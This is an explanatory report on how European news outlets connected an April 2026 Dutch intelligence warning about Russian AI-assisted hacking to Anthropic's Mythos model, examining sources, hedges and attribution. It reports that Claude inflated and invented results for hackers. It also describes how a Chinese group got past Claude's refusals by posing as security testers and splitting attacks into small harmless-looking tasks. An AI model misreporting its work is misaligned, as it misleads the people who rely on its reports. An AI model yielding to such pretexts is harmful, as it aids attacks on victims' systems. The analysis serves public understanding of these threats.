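# European coverage linking the April 2026 Dutch warning on Russian AI cyberattacks to Anthropic's Mythos model

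## The Dutch report, the Mythos model and how they met in the news

On 21 April 2026 the Dutch Military Intelligence and Security Service (MIVD) published its public report on the previous year, *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025*. In one short passage, it said that Russian hackers can attack at a high pace, partly because they automate some of the work, including with artificial intelligence (AI). Politico, a news outlet that covers European politics, reported the warning the same day. Its article also described concern about Claude Mythos Preview ("Mythos"), a new AI model from the American company Anthropic. Other outlets soon covered the two topics together. *Rusia își intensifică atacurile cibernetice în Europa cu ajutorul inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian article in Adevărul that credits Politico, moves directly from the MIVD's warning to the fear that Mythos might outdo humans at finding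 and exploiting software flaws.

The MIVD did not name an AI model in its passage on Russian hackers, and Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public. Whether the two concerns should be linked depends on what the MIVD and Anthropic each claimed and how they could know it.

### The MIVD and its annual report

The MIVD falls under the Dutch minister of defence. Its civilian counterpart, the General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD), falls under the minister of the interior. Both work under a 2017 intelligence act, the *Wet op de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten 20..* (Eerste Kamer, 2017, text as passed by the lower house). Under that act the MIVD studies the armed forces of other countries, investigates threats to the security and readiness of the Dutch forces, and screens people for sensitive posts. Its officers have no power to investigate crimes, so when a minor mapped the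 computer networks of embassies in The Hague for a pro-Russian hacker group, the MIVD sent the police an official notice and the police made the arrests.

Each year before 1 May, the responsible ministers must give both houses of parliament a public account of the services' work in the past calendar year. It must cover the subjects each service concentrated on and those it will take up in the current year. *Brief van de minister van Defensie* (Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2026), the defence minister's two-sentence covering letter to the senate, presented the report as the MIVD's account of its work in the past year. The report is therefore mainly meant for democratic accountability, not for giving network administrators technical warnings, which the MIVD sometimes publishes separately. In 2025, for instance, it joined the AIVD and other partners in a report on the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon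 and its methods.

Under the same article of the act, the public report must leave out the means a service used in particular cases, its secret sources, and the current state of its knowledge. The last of these matters most for a sentence about Russian hackers and AI. If the MIVD named the AI tools a Russian group used and the step of an attack at which it used them, the group would learn how much the Dutch know about its operations, so the public report gives the MIVD's judgement without the evidence behind it.

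The services hold more material than they publish. They must label the data they process with either an indication of its reliability or a reference to its source, and a minister may share the withheld material with parliament in confidence. Two outside bodies also supervise the MIVD, and one of them must approve the most intrusive methods in advance. But according to the MIVD, these bodies assess whether the service keeps to the law, which doesn't tell a reader whether a particular judgement about Russia is correct. The annual report gives the considered view of people with access that almost nobody else has, and outsiders mostly have to accept or reject its claims without being able to check them.

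### What Anthropic had announced

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, two weeks before the Dutch report. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a general-purpose model whose skill at hacking came from its general strength in programming and reasoning. Anthropic restricted access from the first day. It gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for weaknesses in their own systems. It named this programme Project Glasswing and said it did not plan to make Mythos generally available. On the same day, the cloud company Amazon Web Services offered the model to its customers only as a closed trial, as the title of its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) indicates.

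Anthropic's stated reason was that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. At least one outside observer, Willison (2026), accepted the need for caution at once in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Still, in April most of the evidence for Anthropic's claim came from the company itself, which had made the model and would charge participants by volume once they had used up $100 million in free credits. This commercial interest does not make the claim false.

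### April 2026 in order

The two stories came together partly because of timing. The MIVD published its report, which dealt mainly with 2025, in late April because the law sets a deadline of 1 May. Anthropic chose when to announce Mythos, and the Dutch warning would still have come out in April if the company had waited until June.

A second Dutch report, easily confused with the first, followed within days. An internal note, the AIVD's *Beslisnota bij aanbiedingsbrieven Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), shows that by 16 April the civilian service had scheduled its own report for 23 April. Heerma (2026), the interior minister, sent it to parliament that day with *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*. The report covered broader themes, from Russian and Chinese espionage to jihadism and the far right, according to DutchNews.nl's *The Netherlands faces more threats, at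 home and abroad* (2026), which does not mention AI. A day later, Infobae's *Países Bajos señaló a Rusia y China como los principales riesgos* (2026) covered both services and correctly attributed the sentence about Russia and AI to the MIVD.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos and Project Glasswing, with access for selected organisations only |
| 21 April | The MIVD publishes its annual report for 2025; Politico reports the passage on Russia and AI together with the worry about Mythos |
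| 23 April | The AIVD presents its own annual report for 2025 |
| 24 April | Infobae reports on the two Dutch services together |

### Four terms from computer security

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets an attacker make the software do something it should not. Suppose an energy company shows each customer's bill on a web page whose address ends in the customer number. If you can change the last digit and see another customer's bill, the site has a vulnerability.

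An *exploit* is the code or procedure that makes use of the flaw. For the billing site, a few lines of code that try every customer number and save each bill would be enough. Many exploits are far harder to write, so someone who knows that a flaw exists may still have a lot of work to do before they have a working attack.

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists yet. The hole in the billing site is a zero-day as long as only the customer who found it knows about it. In a serious case in the Netherlands in the summer of 2025, attackers used unknown flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages traffic into an organisation's network. The Public Prosecution Service was among the victims.

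In *phishing*, an attacker sends a message that tricks someone into giving up access or installing malicious software. The most familiar example is a text about a waiting parcel that asks for your bank login. *Spearphishing* is phishing aimed at a chosen person or small group, often with details that make the message look genuine.

In March 2026, the two Dutch services warned about a Russian phishing campaign against Signal and WhatsApp users that succeeded without advanced technical skill. OKDiario's *El nuevo arma de Putin no es un misil, es una IA* explains that the attackers posed as support staff and asked for codes. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that they also misused the function that lets people read their chats on a laptop. Once inside, they could read everything without breaking the apps' encryption. They got into the accounts of several Dutch government employees. The MIVD's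 account of the campaign does not mention AI.

### Faster attacks and new ways in

AI could help an attacker in two quite different ways, and the April stories had one of each.

Automation and AI let hackers use their existing methods on many more targets. For example, if many web shops have not installed a published fix for a known flaw in their software, a small team working by hand might try a few dozen of them in a day. With good automation, it can try thousands overnight, while an AI model writes a plausible email to each owner. Adevărul describes hours of manual work cut to seconds and several attacks running at once. OKDiario writes that repetitive tasks become almost industrial, so campaigns grow without more people. A shop that has installed the fix and whose staff distrust odd emails is still fairly safe, though it has to withstand more attempts.

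If someone reads the code of that same web-shop software and finds a flaw that nobody has reported, the careful shop is as exposed as the careless one, because there is no fix to install. The flaw gives attackers a new way in that more speed alone would not have produced.

The MIVD's passage on Russia is about the first kind of help, pace, and gives automation as one reason for it. Anthropic's claim about Mythos is mostly about the second kind. One of its examples was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being unusually secure.

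The line between speed and new capability blurs in places. In its chapter on China, the MIVD reports that Chinese hackers use zero-days and also turn already published flaws into working attacks very quickly. To exploit a published flaw, somebody still has to write the exploit before defenders install the fix, and a model that is good at writing exploits would leave defenders less time. That is probably a bit of both speed and new capability. Part of Anthropic's argument was that finding flaws now takes far less money, effort and expertise, which is a claim about efficiency even when the flaw found is new. A workable test is whether a remedy already existed when the attack came, since defenders can protect themselves by keeping up only if there was one.

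The Chinese case also suggests that governments don't need AI to find new ways into systems. In 2025 the MIVD saw several parts of a single Chinese army unit compete to find vulnerabilities in one type of edge device, the class of equipment that includes routers and firewalls. They had the support of a large network of companies and research institutes with specialist knowledge of Western technology. A model like Mythos might make that skill less scarce, so that more governments and gangs could have it.

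Later in the year, Dutch officials went beyond speed and described AI's effect on the threat more broadly than the April passage on Russia had. In September, seven government bodies, including the MIVD, warned in the AIVD's *AI versnelt de dreiging* (2026) that AI was making attacks larger, more numerous and more complex. In November, the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV) said in the subtitle of *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026* (2026) that AI "accelerates, deepens and broadens" the threat.

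### Claims about states and claims about models

The two warnings also concern different things. The MIVD made a *state-level claim*, which is about what a government's hackers do or can do, when it said that Russian hackers attack faster with AI. The claim that Mythos may beat humans at finding and exploiting flaws is a *model-level claim*, about what a particular AI model can do.

The distinction between state-level and model-level claims is separate from the one between speed and new capability, although the two happened to coincide in April. The MIVD's remarks on Chinese zero-days are state-level and concern new ways into systems. AWS's statement that Mythos needs less manual guidance than earlier models is a model-level claim about saving labour.

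A state-level claim requires watching the hackers, through traces in victims' networks, intercepted messages or informants, and the watchers usually have to keep their methods secret. A model-level claim can rest on tests that anyone with access to the model can repeat. Anthropic also withheld material, since publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But for many of those flaws it published cryptographic hashes, short digital fingerprints of the withheld details. When the details come out, outsiders can check them against the hashes to confirm that Anthropic had them in April, a kind of check that the MIVD's readers don't have.

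Linking the Dutch warning to Mythos requires a further claim, that Russian hackers have Mythos or something equally good, or soon will. The MIVD did not make that claim in its passage on Russian hackers, and neither did Anthropic, though Anthropic came fairly close. In its announcement of 7 April, Anthropic listed Russia among the states whose attacks threaten civilian infrastructure and military readiness, and predicted that abilities like those of Mythos would spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. The journalists who mentioned Russia and Mythos together two weeks later therefore had a precedent in that announcement. But Anthropic was forecasting the abilities of AI models in general, and it gave no date and no evidence about what Russian hackers were using.

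## What the MIVD wrote about Russia and AI, and what supports it

The MIVD made its claim about Russian hackers and AI in three sentences on page 12 of a 48-page report. In English they read:

1. The MIVD observes that Russian capabilities for carrying out cyberattacks are growing.
2. Russian actors can carry out their cyberattacks at a high pace.
3. This is partly because they can partly automate their attacks, also with artificial intelligence.

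"Actors" is the MIVD's term for hacking groups. Three words in the last sentence limit the claim considerably, and a news story can easily omit them. The first "partly" (*mede* in Dutch) means that automation is only one cause of the high pace, and the MIVD doesn't list the others. The second (*deels*) means that people still do some of the work. "Also" (*ook*) means that AI is one of several ways the work is automated. Hackers have used ordinary scripts to automate repetitive tasks for decades, and such scripts could still account for most of the automation.

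Together, the hedges leave AI's contribution to the Russian groups' speed unclear. If automation explains half of that speed and AI does a fifth of the automated work, AI explains about a tenth of the speed. If both shares are nine tenths, AI explains about 80 per cent. The third sentence would be true in either case, and the MIVD gave no figures, so its wording does not establish that AI is the main reason for the pace.

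"This" in the third sentence refers to the pace, so the MIVD did not attribute the growth in Russian capabilities to AI. It also called the pace high but did not say it was higher than a year earlier.

Even so, the MIVD states as fact that Russian hackers can already automate attacks with AI. It could have used softer wording, as it did in its chapter on China, where it "estimates" several things, such as how well the Chinese army can combine hacking with military operations.

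Two days later the AIVD, the civilian service, published almost the same sentences in its own annual report, this time in the name of both services. The two investigate the Russian threat together, so the AIVD report doesn't independently confirm the claim, but it does show that the AIVD endorsed it.

### The rest of the passage on Russia

The MIVD surrounds those three sentences with a description of what Russian hackers did in 2025. The number of groups is rising. Some have direct ties to the Russian intelligence services, while others have looser ties to the government but still have its support. Their methods range from fairly simple spearphishing to advanced malware. The groups break into government systems in the Netherlands and other EU and NATO countries to gather information, for example about support for Ukraine, and some are investing in the ability to sabotage systems later.

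The MIVD names one group, LAUNDRY BEAR, which the two Dutch services identified in 2024 and exposed in May 2025. It had stolen the work contact details of Dutch police staff. The services think the police were an opportunistic target, since the group mostly targets organisations relevant to Russia's war, such as NATO defence ministries, military units and arms suppliers. The group remained active after the exposure.

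The passage also covers the campaign against Signal and WhatsApp accounts. The MIVD adds that the attackers could take over an account completely, so that the victim's contacts thought they were writing to someone they trusted while the hackers received the messages.

The MIVD reports that the Russian army uses stolen information, such as the locations of Ukrainian soldiers, during operations. Ukraine is also Russia's first priority for digital sabotage, especially its energy and logistics sectors. If the war in Ukraine ends, Russian groups may direct more of their capacity at NATO and EU countries, including the Netherlands. The AIVD adds that in 2025 the two services saw no acute, successful Russian cyber-sabotage on Dutch soil.

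The MIVD doesn't link AI to any of these cases. Its sentence on AI is about Russian hackers in general, without specifying which groups use AI, at which step of an attack, or with what result. Several of the cases would not have required AI. The Record's *Russia stepping up hybrid attacks, preparing for long standoff with West*, about a joint assessment the two services published earlier in 2026, describes how hackers linked to Russia got into the controls of a public fountain in a Dutch city. The article also covers LAUNDRY BEAR but doesn't mention AI.

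AI comes up on five other pages of the MIVD's report. The service describes it as part of a technological revolution whose consequences nobody can yet foresee, as a complication for decisions about nuclear weapons, and as a priority of the Chinese armed forces. It also says the rapid advance of AI is one of the things intensifying threats to the Netherlands. The remaining mentions, in the chapter on the MIVD's own organisation, are about its use of AI to process data. The report names no AI model.

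The AIVD wrote more about AI in hacking than the MIVD did, though not about Russia in particular. According to its report, generative AI lets people with limited technical knowledge automate a growing part of an attack and work faster and on a larger scale. The report also describes attackers who use automation to search systematically for vulnerabilities or to hit several targets at once, and it says that AI considerably speeds up the development of new means of attack. This is closer to the worry about Mythos than anything in the MIVD's three sentences, but it doesn't establish that Russian groups had these capabilities.

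### Zero-days, in the chapter on China

The MIVD report discusses AI and unknown software flaws separately, though a reader coming from a story about Mythos might expect to find them together. It covers the hunt for vulnerabilities on page 16, in its chapter on China, under the heading "Access to vulnerabilities". The zero-days and the rival teams inside one Chinese army unit both come from that section. The MIVD also predicts there that 2026 will bring more campaigns that exploit vulnerabilities, including those in routers, firewalls and the VPN products that let staff log in remotely.

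The MIVD attributes China's hacking strength to people and organisation. The Chinese army reorganised its hacking units in 2024 and brought their technical skills together. The MIVD concludes that China is now probably level with the United States in offensive hacking. It also estimates that defenders probably detect only a limited part of Chinese operations against Dutch interests. AI is not part of this explanation and appears only on the next page, in a list of technologies that China wants for its armed forces.

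Outside the China chapter, the MIVD mentions unknown flaws (zero-days) when describing the 2025 Citrix attacks, but does not name a country there. The AIVD reports that zero-day incidents are increasing, but also does not say who is behind them.

The MIVD wrote about AI in hacking when discussing Russia and about zero-days when discussing China, but didn't cover both topics for either country. Russian groups may well use zero-days too, and the MIVD may know about it. But anyone who argues from this report that Russia is using AI to find unknown flaws has to combine a sentence about one country with a paragraph about the other.

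### What had changed since the year before

The sentence on AI appears to have been new. In the MIVD's previous annual report, *Openbaar jaarverslag 2024* (2025), the passages on Russian cyber-espionage, cyber operations and sabotage do not mention AI as a means of attack. The MIVD did write that more groups were working for or with the Russian state, and that state-supported groups were gaining technical skill. It also reported a sabotage attack on the control system of a public facility, the first of its kind in the Netherlands as far as it knew.

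The earlier report discusses AI under digital influence. The MIVD had established that Russia was well advanced in making AI usable for online influence operations, which are campaigns to sway public opinion. A year later, the MIVD also wrote about AI in hacking. The two reports don't show whether Russian groups started using AI for hacking in 2025, or were already doing so and the MIVD only then learned of it or decided to publish it.

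In the earlier report, the MIVD used the same phrase, "high pace", about Chinese hackers, who often exploited software flaws within hours or days of their publication. One such campaign could hit tens of thousands of organisations. The MIVD did not cite AI as an explanation. A well-organised state service can evidently work very fast without it, which is another reason to take the word "partly" seriously.

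### Five hundred messages

Spearphishing is the simplest example of what automation gives an attacker. Suppose a group wants to send 500 officials messages that each mention the recipient's job, a recent trip or a colleague. If each message takes 20 minutes to research and write, the batch takes about 167 hours, or a month's work for one employee. If an AI model does the research and writing and a person spends one minute checking each message, the batch takes a little over 8 hours. The figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. People only have to check the messages, and the time that takes limits how fast the group can send them.

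Suppose 2 per cent of recipients fall for such a message. The batch of 500 yields about 10 victims however the group wrote it. But if the group can find 10,000 people worth writing to, it can now message all of them in the 167 hours that the first batch took by hand, and expect about 200 victims.

It could also aim more messages at one organisation. If each message has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* messages succeeds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for 5 messages and 87 per cent for 100. The real figure would be lower, because the first employee to notice something odd will usually warn the others. Sending more messages is still dangerous, even when the method is old.

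Sending more messages doesn't give attackers a new way in. Each one works only if the recipient hands over a code, approves a login or installs a file. If the organisation's systems refuse the kind of login the attacker wants, additional messages fail for the same reason as the first. That is why the AIVD could combine its warning about AI with simple advice. It quotes a 2025 Dutch government assessment, according to which many incidents happen because organisations neglect basic digital hygiene, and an average organisation should start with the basics.

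### Russian hackers who used Claude

Since the MIVD cannot publish its evidence, support for its claim has to come from cases that others have described. An early one is LAMEHUG, malware that CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported in July 2025. It used an openly available AI language model to generate commands, then ran them to collect information and documents from infected computers. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. LAMEHUG is good evidence that a Russian group was trying out AI in 2025, but it is weak evidence that AI made the group any faster, because an ordinary script could have done the same job.

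In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a much fuller case. The company had found a Russian espionage group that used Claude, the AI model family that includes Mythos, in nearly every part of its work. The group used it to gather information about targets, set up and run phishing campaigns, carry out some steps inside victims' systems, keep access to accounts, and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People stepped in mainly to refine the instructions for the automated process.

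One use of AI is directly relevant to pace. When security companies learn to recognise a hacking tool, their customers' computers start to block it, and the hackers have to change it, which used to take time and money. The Russian group used AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, to check whether security products detected its malware. When the malware was detected, the agents altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders, "at least in theory". Defences that don't depend on recognising a particular tool, such as stricter rules for logging in, remain useful.

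The attribution of the group to the Russian state is about as good as public attributions usually get. Anthropic carefully described its attribution as "consistent with" public reporting that connects the group to Midnight Blizzard, and it pointed to a Russian-speaking operator and to methods and targets typical of Russian state espionage. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and that Microsoft had traced part of the same activity, the hacking of hotel Wi-Fi, to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard. The two companies had different information about the group and reached compatible conclusions, though not entirely independently, since Anthropic cites Microsoft's research.

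Microsoft also supports the point about AI. It said in August that AI helped run a significant portion of the group's operations, according to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine*. "A significant portion" is about as vague as the MIVD's "partly", but it comes from a company that does not make Claude.

Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations among the targets, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. It also stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. AI did much of the work in these operations, but we can't tell from these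 results how much the group would have stolen without it. Anthropic says that automation made the group faster, but it published no comparison with the group's earlier speed.

The group mostly broke in by familiar methods: deceptive messages, stolen passwords and fake software updates. Martin notes that, by Anthropic's own account, AI is not replacing such methods. But the group also found flaws in video-streaming services that gave it access to live cameras, and it had a kit for breaking into phones. Anthropic doesn't say that AI discovered the camera flaws. The September report's clearest case involving AI and zero-days is that of a Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members Anthropic identified as university students. Martin recounts that this group ran an automated search for vulnerabilities and found several zero-days in a major security product. This matches the division between Russia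 and China in the MIVD's report, though two cases from one company are too few to establish a pattern.

In the Russian case, the group connected its own devices to victims' WhatsApp accounts and copied their conversations, much as the hackers in the campaign against Dutch officials did. This similarity does not establish that AI was used in the Dutch campaign. Many groups can use the same technique, and neither Anthropic nor the Dutch services made that connection.

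Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, whereas the MIVD published in April 2026 and was writing mainly about 2025. This case is therefore probably not the evidence the MIVD had. It does show that Russian state hackers were doing the kind of thing the MIVD described, at about the same time or soon after, and on a scale that makes the MIVD's wording look cautious.

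It is harder to say how common such cases are. Anthropic presents its examples as the most notable ones, not as typical misuse, and Martin points out that the company gave no broader figures on scale. A separate Anthropic analysis covered 832 accounts banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that number includes all kinds of users, so it is of little use for estimating Russian activity. AI companies also see only what happens on their own systems, so they would miss a group that runs an openly available model on its own computers. The public cases are therefore a lower limit on Russian use of AI, and nobody outside the intelligence services knows how much higher the true level is.

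In all the hacking cases in the September report, the users worked with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the less restricted models in the Claude family. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos. The Russian group became faster with tools that were already widely available. This fits the MIVD's sentence without requiring a model like Mythos.

### The Chinese campaign of 2025

The best-documented early example of a state automating its attacks with AI is Chinese. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published five months before the MIVD's report, describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful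 of successful break-ins.

The operators chose the targets. Claude then explored the targets' networks, looked for weak points, tested stolen passwords and sorted what it found, often on several targets at once. Because Anthropic trains its models to refuse such work, the operators pretended to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. People had to approve the important steps, such as moving from exploration to a break-in or deciding which data to take.

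Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on steps of the attack as opposed to the decisions about it. The company based the figure on the volume and rhythm of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. Two examples in its report show how the time was divided:

| Task | Claude's part | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weak point | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
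| Copying and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

On these figures, an operator who did nothing else could supervise about 20 such tasks at the same time. As with phishing, the operator's part in a whole break-in shrinks to checking the work, so the same staff can attack more targets.

Claude also gave the hackers some of the second kind of help, finding new ways into systems. It found weak points in the targets' systems and wrote code to exploit at least one of them. But Anthropic emphasises that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available security tools and did little advanced exploit development. It does not say whether fixes already existed for the flaws they used. The campaign was new mainly in how the hackers connected existing tools and had an AI model run them.

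The MIVD's claim about Russia looks less well supported by comparison. Anthropic gave the number of targets, estimated the AI's share of the work, and described what people still did and what went wrong. The MIVD gave none of these details. Anthropic's attribution, however, is weaker in the Chinese case than in the Russian one. In 2025 it called the hackers a Chinese state-sponsored group without explaining in its report how it knew, and in September 2026 it described the same operation as the work of a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign. For the Russian group, Anthropic gave some of its reasons, and Microsoft's research pointed to the same conclusion.

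Claude also often exaggerated its results to the Chinese hackers and sometimes made them up, which helps explain why automation remained partial. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully automatic attacks. Such checks take more work than the one minute per message in the phishing example. Errors also matter more here, because a false report of a stolen password can send an operator off to use access that doesn't exist, while a clumsy phishing message loses the sender one recipient. Anthropic did not mention this problem in its account of the Russian group ten months later. The models had improved by then, but the company did not say whether the errors had stopped or the Russians had found an easier way to catch them.

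## How Politico put the two concerns in one story

Politico published "Russia uses AI to hack Europe, Dutch intelligence warns" on the day the MIVD released its report. This account of the article relies on Adevărul's Romanian version, which credits Politico and follows it closely, so the wording may differ a little from the original. Infobae's *Rusia utiliza la inteligencia artificial para intensificar sus ciberataques contra infraestructuras* (2026) and LB.ua's *Розвідка Нідерландів* (2026) also credit Politico. Where all three agree, the point almost certainly comes from Politico.

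| Step, in Adevărul's order | Whose claim it is |
|---|---|
| Russia uses AI to speed up its attacks on Europe, and the threat is expected to grow | The reporter's summary, credited to the MIVD |
| Russian capabilities are growing, the pace is high, and partial automation is one reason | The MIVD, in quotation marks |
| The warning comes at an especially tense moment for cybersecurity | The reporter |
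| Mythos might outdo humans at finding and exploiting flaws | Unnamed experts, repeating a claim that began with Anthropic |
| Once widely available, it could give malicious actors an unprecedented ability to break into critical systems | Unnamed experts |
| A small group of companies and organisations has access while the developers assess the risks | The reporter, in line with Anthropic's announcement |
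| AI cuts hours of manual work to seconds and allows many attacks at once | Nobody named |
| AI produces convincing phishing emails, cloned voices and deepfake videos | Nobody named |
| Recent incidents in Europe (not in Adevărul) | The reporter |
| Defenders use AI too, to watch networks and spot suspicious behaviour | Nobody named |

### The quotation and the opening line

The quotation is accurate in substance and keeps all three of the MIVD's hedges, but it shortens the first sentence. The MIVD wrote that Russian capabilities "for carrying out cyberattacks" are growing. The shortened version, "Russian capabilities are growing", also appears in UNITED24 Media's *AI-Enhanced Cyberattacks From Russia Pose Growing Threat to Europe, Dutch Intelligence Says*. Few readers of an article about hacking will misunderstand it.

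The opening line is less precise. Politico writes that Russia uses AI to accelerate its attacks, but the MIVD did not report any increase in their speed. The words "on Europe" are fair, because the MIVD begins its section on Russian hacking by observing that Russian groups are very active against Europe, as in earlier years.

Politico chose to make AI the news. Blik op nieuws' *MIVD*, a Dutch article based on the service's own announcement, covers rival great powers, Chinese support for Russia's war and Chinese espionage, but doesn't mention AI. Still, the sentence on AI was new that year, and a reporter who covers cybersecurity had good reason to pick it out.

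### Whether the MIVD expected the threat to grow

The opening line credits the MIVD with a forecast, and the MIVD did make forecasts about hacking. It mentioned Russian preparations for later sabotage, a possible shift towards NATO and EU countries after the war in Ukraine, and more campaigns exploiting vulnerabilities in 2026. In the version that Blik op nieuws carried, those campaigns are explicitly Chinese. The MIVD also expected the many states with hacking programmes to become more professional by developing their own capabilities and buying commercial tools such as spyware.

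That last forecast comes closest, since Russia is certainly one of those states. But the MIVD doesn't single Russia out there or mention AI in any of these passages.

The MIVD's report contains no prediction that Russian attacks using AI will increase, though most people would take Politico's opening line to mean that it does. UNITED24 Media likewise wrote that the service was predicting an increase. Politico's reporter could reasonably have inferred that the threat will grow, since the hackers' capabilities and the number of groups are both growing now, and may also have spoken to the service. Five months later, in the joint statement on the AIVD's website, the MIVD did forecast that AI will make attacks more frequent, but this was about attacks on the Netherlands in general and did not single out Russia.

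### The tense moment and the model

The remark about a tense moment is the reporter's, and other evidence supports it. A week earlier, the SANS Institute (2026), which trains security professionals, had released an emergency briefing on how to make a security programme "Mythos-ready". More than 60 people wrote it over a weekend, and more than 250 heads of corporate security reviewed it. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, from the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, reports that HackerOne stopped accepting new submissions that April to a programme that pays people for finding flaws in open-source software, because AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed those who had to check them and fix the flaws.

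The Mythos paragraph is harder to trace. Adevărul mentions a fear that the model could surpass humans, and worried experts, but names none of them. Infobae and LB.ua don't name any either. The claim itself began with Anthropic, which had made an exception for the most skilled humans. OKDiario, which cites Anthropic directly, kept both the company's name as the source and the exception. The three retellings of Politico have neither. A company's claim about its own product thus reached readers as the opinion of independent specialists, and in a stronger form. Some specialists did share the worry, so this isn't invented, but a reader could not tell how much of it went back to a single announcement. (Whether the claim was true is a separate question.)

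If Mythos is better than all but the best human hackers, it adds least to organisations that already employ some of the best, as a major intelligence service such as Russia's probably does.

The passage on restricted access is broadly correct. Anthropic had named its main partners but not most of the other organisations with access. However, the experts' warning begins with "once widely available", and Politico says the developers are limiting access "while" they assess the risks. Both phrases imply that a general release was coming, but Anthropic had said it did not plan one for this model. The experts may have meant that other models would soon be as good, which Anthropic also expected. Their warning would then apply to AI models in general, and holding back Mythos would not prevent the danger they describe.

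### General claims about AI

Some retellings kept the line about hours of work shrinking to seconds separate from the MIVD's words, and none of those cites a source for it. The MIVD's passage on Russia contains nothing like it. The claim is plausible for single tasks, such as drafting an email in good Dutch, but much less so for a whole attack. Even in the Chinese campaign of 2025, Claude could need hours to find and exploit a weak point. The line comes so soon after the MIVD's warning that readers can easily attribute it to the service, as Infobae did.

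The passage on phishing, cloned voices and deepfakes is also general. The MIVD did not connect Russian spearphishing with AI, and it did not mention cloned voices or deepfakes in its passage on Russian hacking.

Among the retellings, only Rankiteo's *European Commission* mentions the recent incidents. It is a machine-written summary that links to Politico's article but is weak evidence for the article's exact content. It lists two incidents, the theft and leak of personal data from the European Commission's cloud and Bulgaria's efforts to protect its April parliamentary elections from foreign interference. The summary cites no evidence that AI played a part in either, so Politico seems to have included them as background.

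The story's closing point, that defenders use AI too, is well supported, although the story names no source for it. Before Anthropic announced Mythos, CERT-EU had begun building a system of AI agents that searches applications for flaws, tries to exploit them and writes fixes. The system found real vulnerabilities in widely used kinds of software, and CERT-EU reported them to the people responsible for the software.

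### What the text states and what a reader may conclude

Politico first reports that Russian hackers automate attacks with AI and that the threat will grow. It then describes an AI model that may be better than people at breaking into systems and that its makers are holding back for now. Readers could naturally conclude that Russia's hackers may soon have such a model. The wording makes this conclusion easier to draw, because the MIVD's quotation is about "Russian actors" and the experts are worried about "malicious actors".

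Adevărul puts the line about hours and seconds right after Mythos, so readers could also take it to describe what Mythos does. Infobae and LB.ua put that line before Mythos, and Politico may have too. But all three retellings mention Mythos after the MIVD's warning and before the phishing, so the main impression doesn't depend on which of them kept Politico's order.

The article links the Dutch warning to Mythos only by saying that the warning came when people were worried about the model. It does not claim that Russia has Mythos, has tried to get it or is likely to get it. The experts' warning applies only if Mythos is widely released, and it names no country. The article contains no false sentence about Russia and Mythos, but many readers could still come away believing something that nobody had reported.

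### Whether the two belonged in one story

The best defence of the pairing is that European security officials were making a similar connection. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (April 2026)* (2026) records that CERT-EU published its analysis on 21 April too. The analysis discussed Mythos at length and warned that hostile states could build AI tools for finding flaws, if they had not already. Much of the cybersecurity field was talking about Mythos that day, so a reporter had good reason to include it.

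However, the shared timing links the two concerns only weakly, because the MIVD was writing mainly about 2025. Russian hackers almost certainly did not use Mythos for anything they had automated by the end of that year. CERT-EU's warning about hostile states came from experience with its own system, built with publicly available models, and also had little to do with Mythos. That experience strengthens the case for worrying about hostile states using AI, but makes Mythos less important to that worry.

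Pairing the two concerns is also defensible because both are about speed and scale. Fast attackers and a model that finds flaws quickly both leave defenders less time. CERT-EU cites a Google estimate that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018, and now start about seven days before a fix exists. Large organisations often need 30 to 60 days to install a fix, so on these averages one that takes 30 days is exposed for about 37 days. The estimate covers all attackers and doesn't isolate the effect of AI, but it explains why defenders would consider the two concerns together.

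But working faster is a different ability from finding new ways into systems. The difference matters for Russia because, as CERT-EU points out, state-linked hackers have long searched for vulnerabilities on a scale that most defenders can't match. In its view, AI mainly changes "who else" can work at that tempo. If so, criminals and small groups would gain more from a model like Mythos than Russia's best hackers would. A good defence of the article is that the MIVD also counts groups further removed from the Russian state, and that some Russian operations are fairly simple. Those groups might gain a great deal, but Politico's article doesn't seem to have made that argument.
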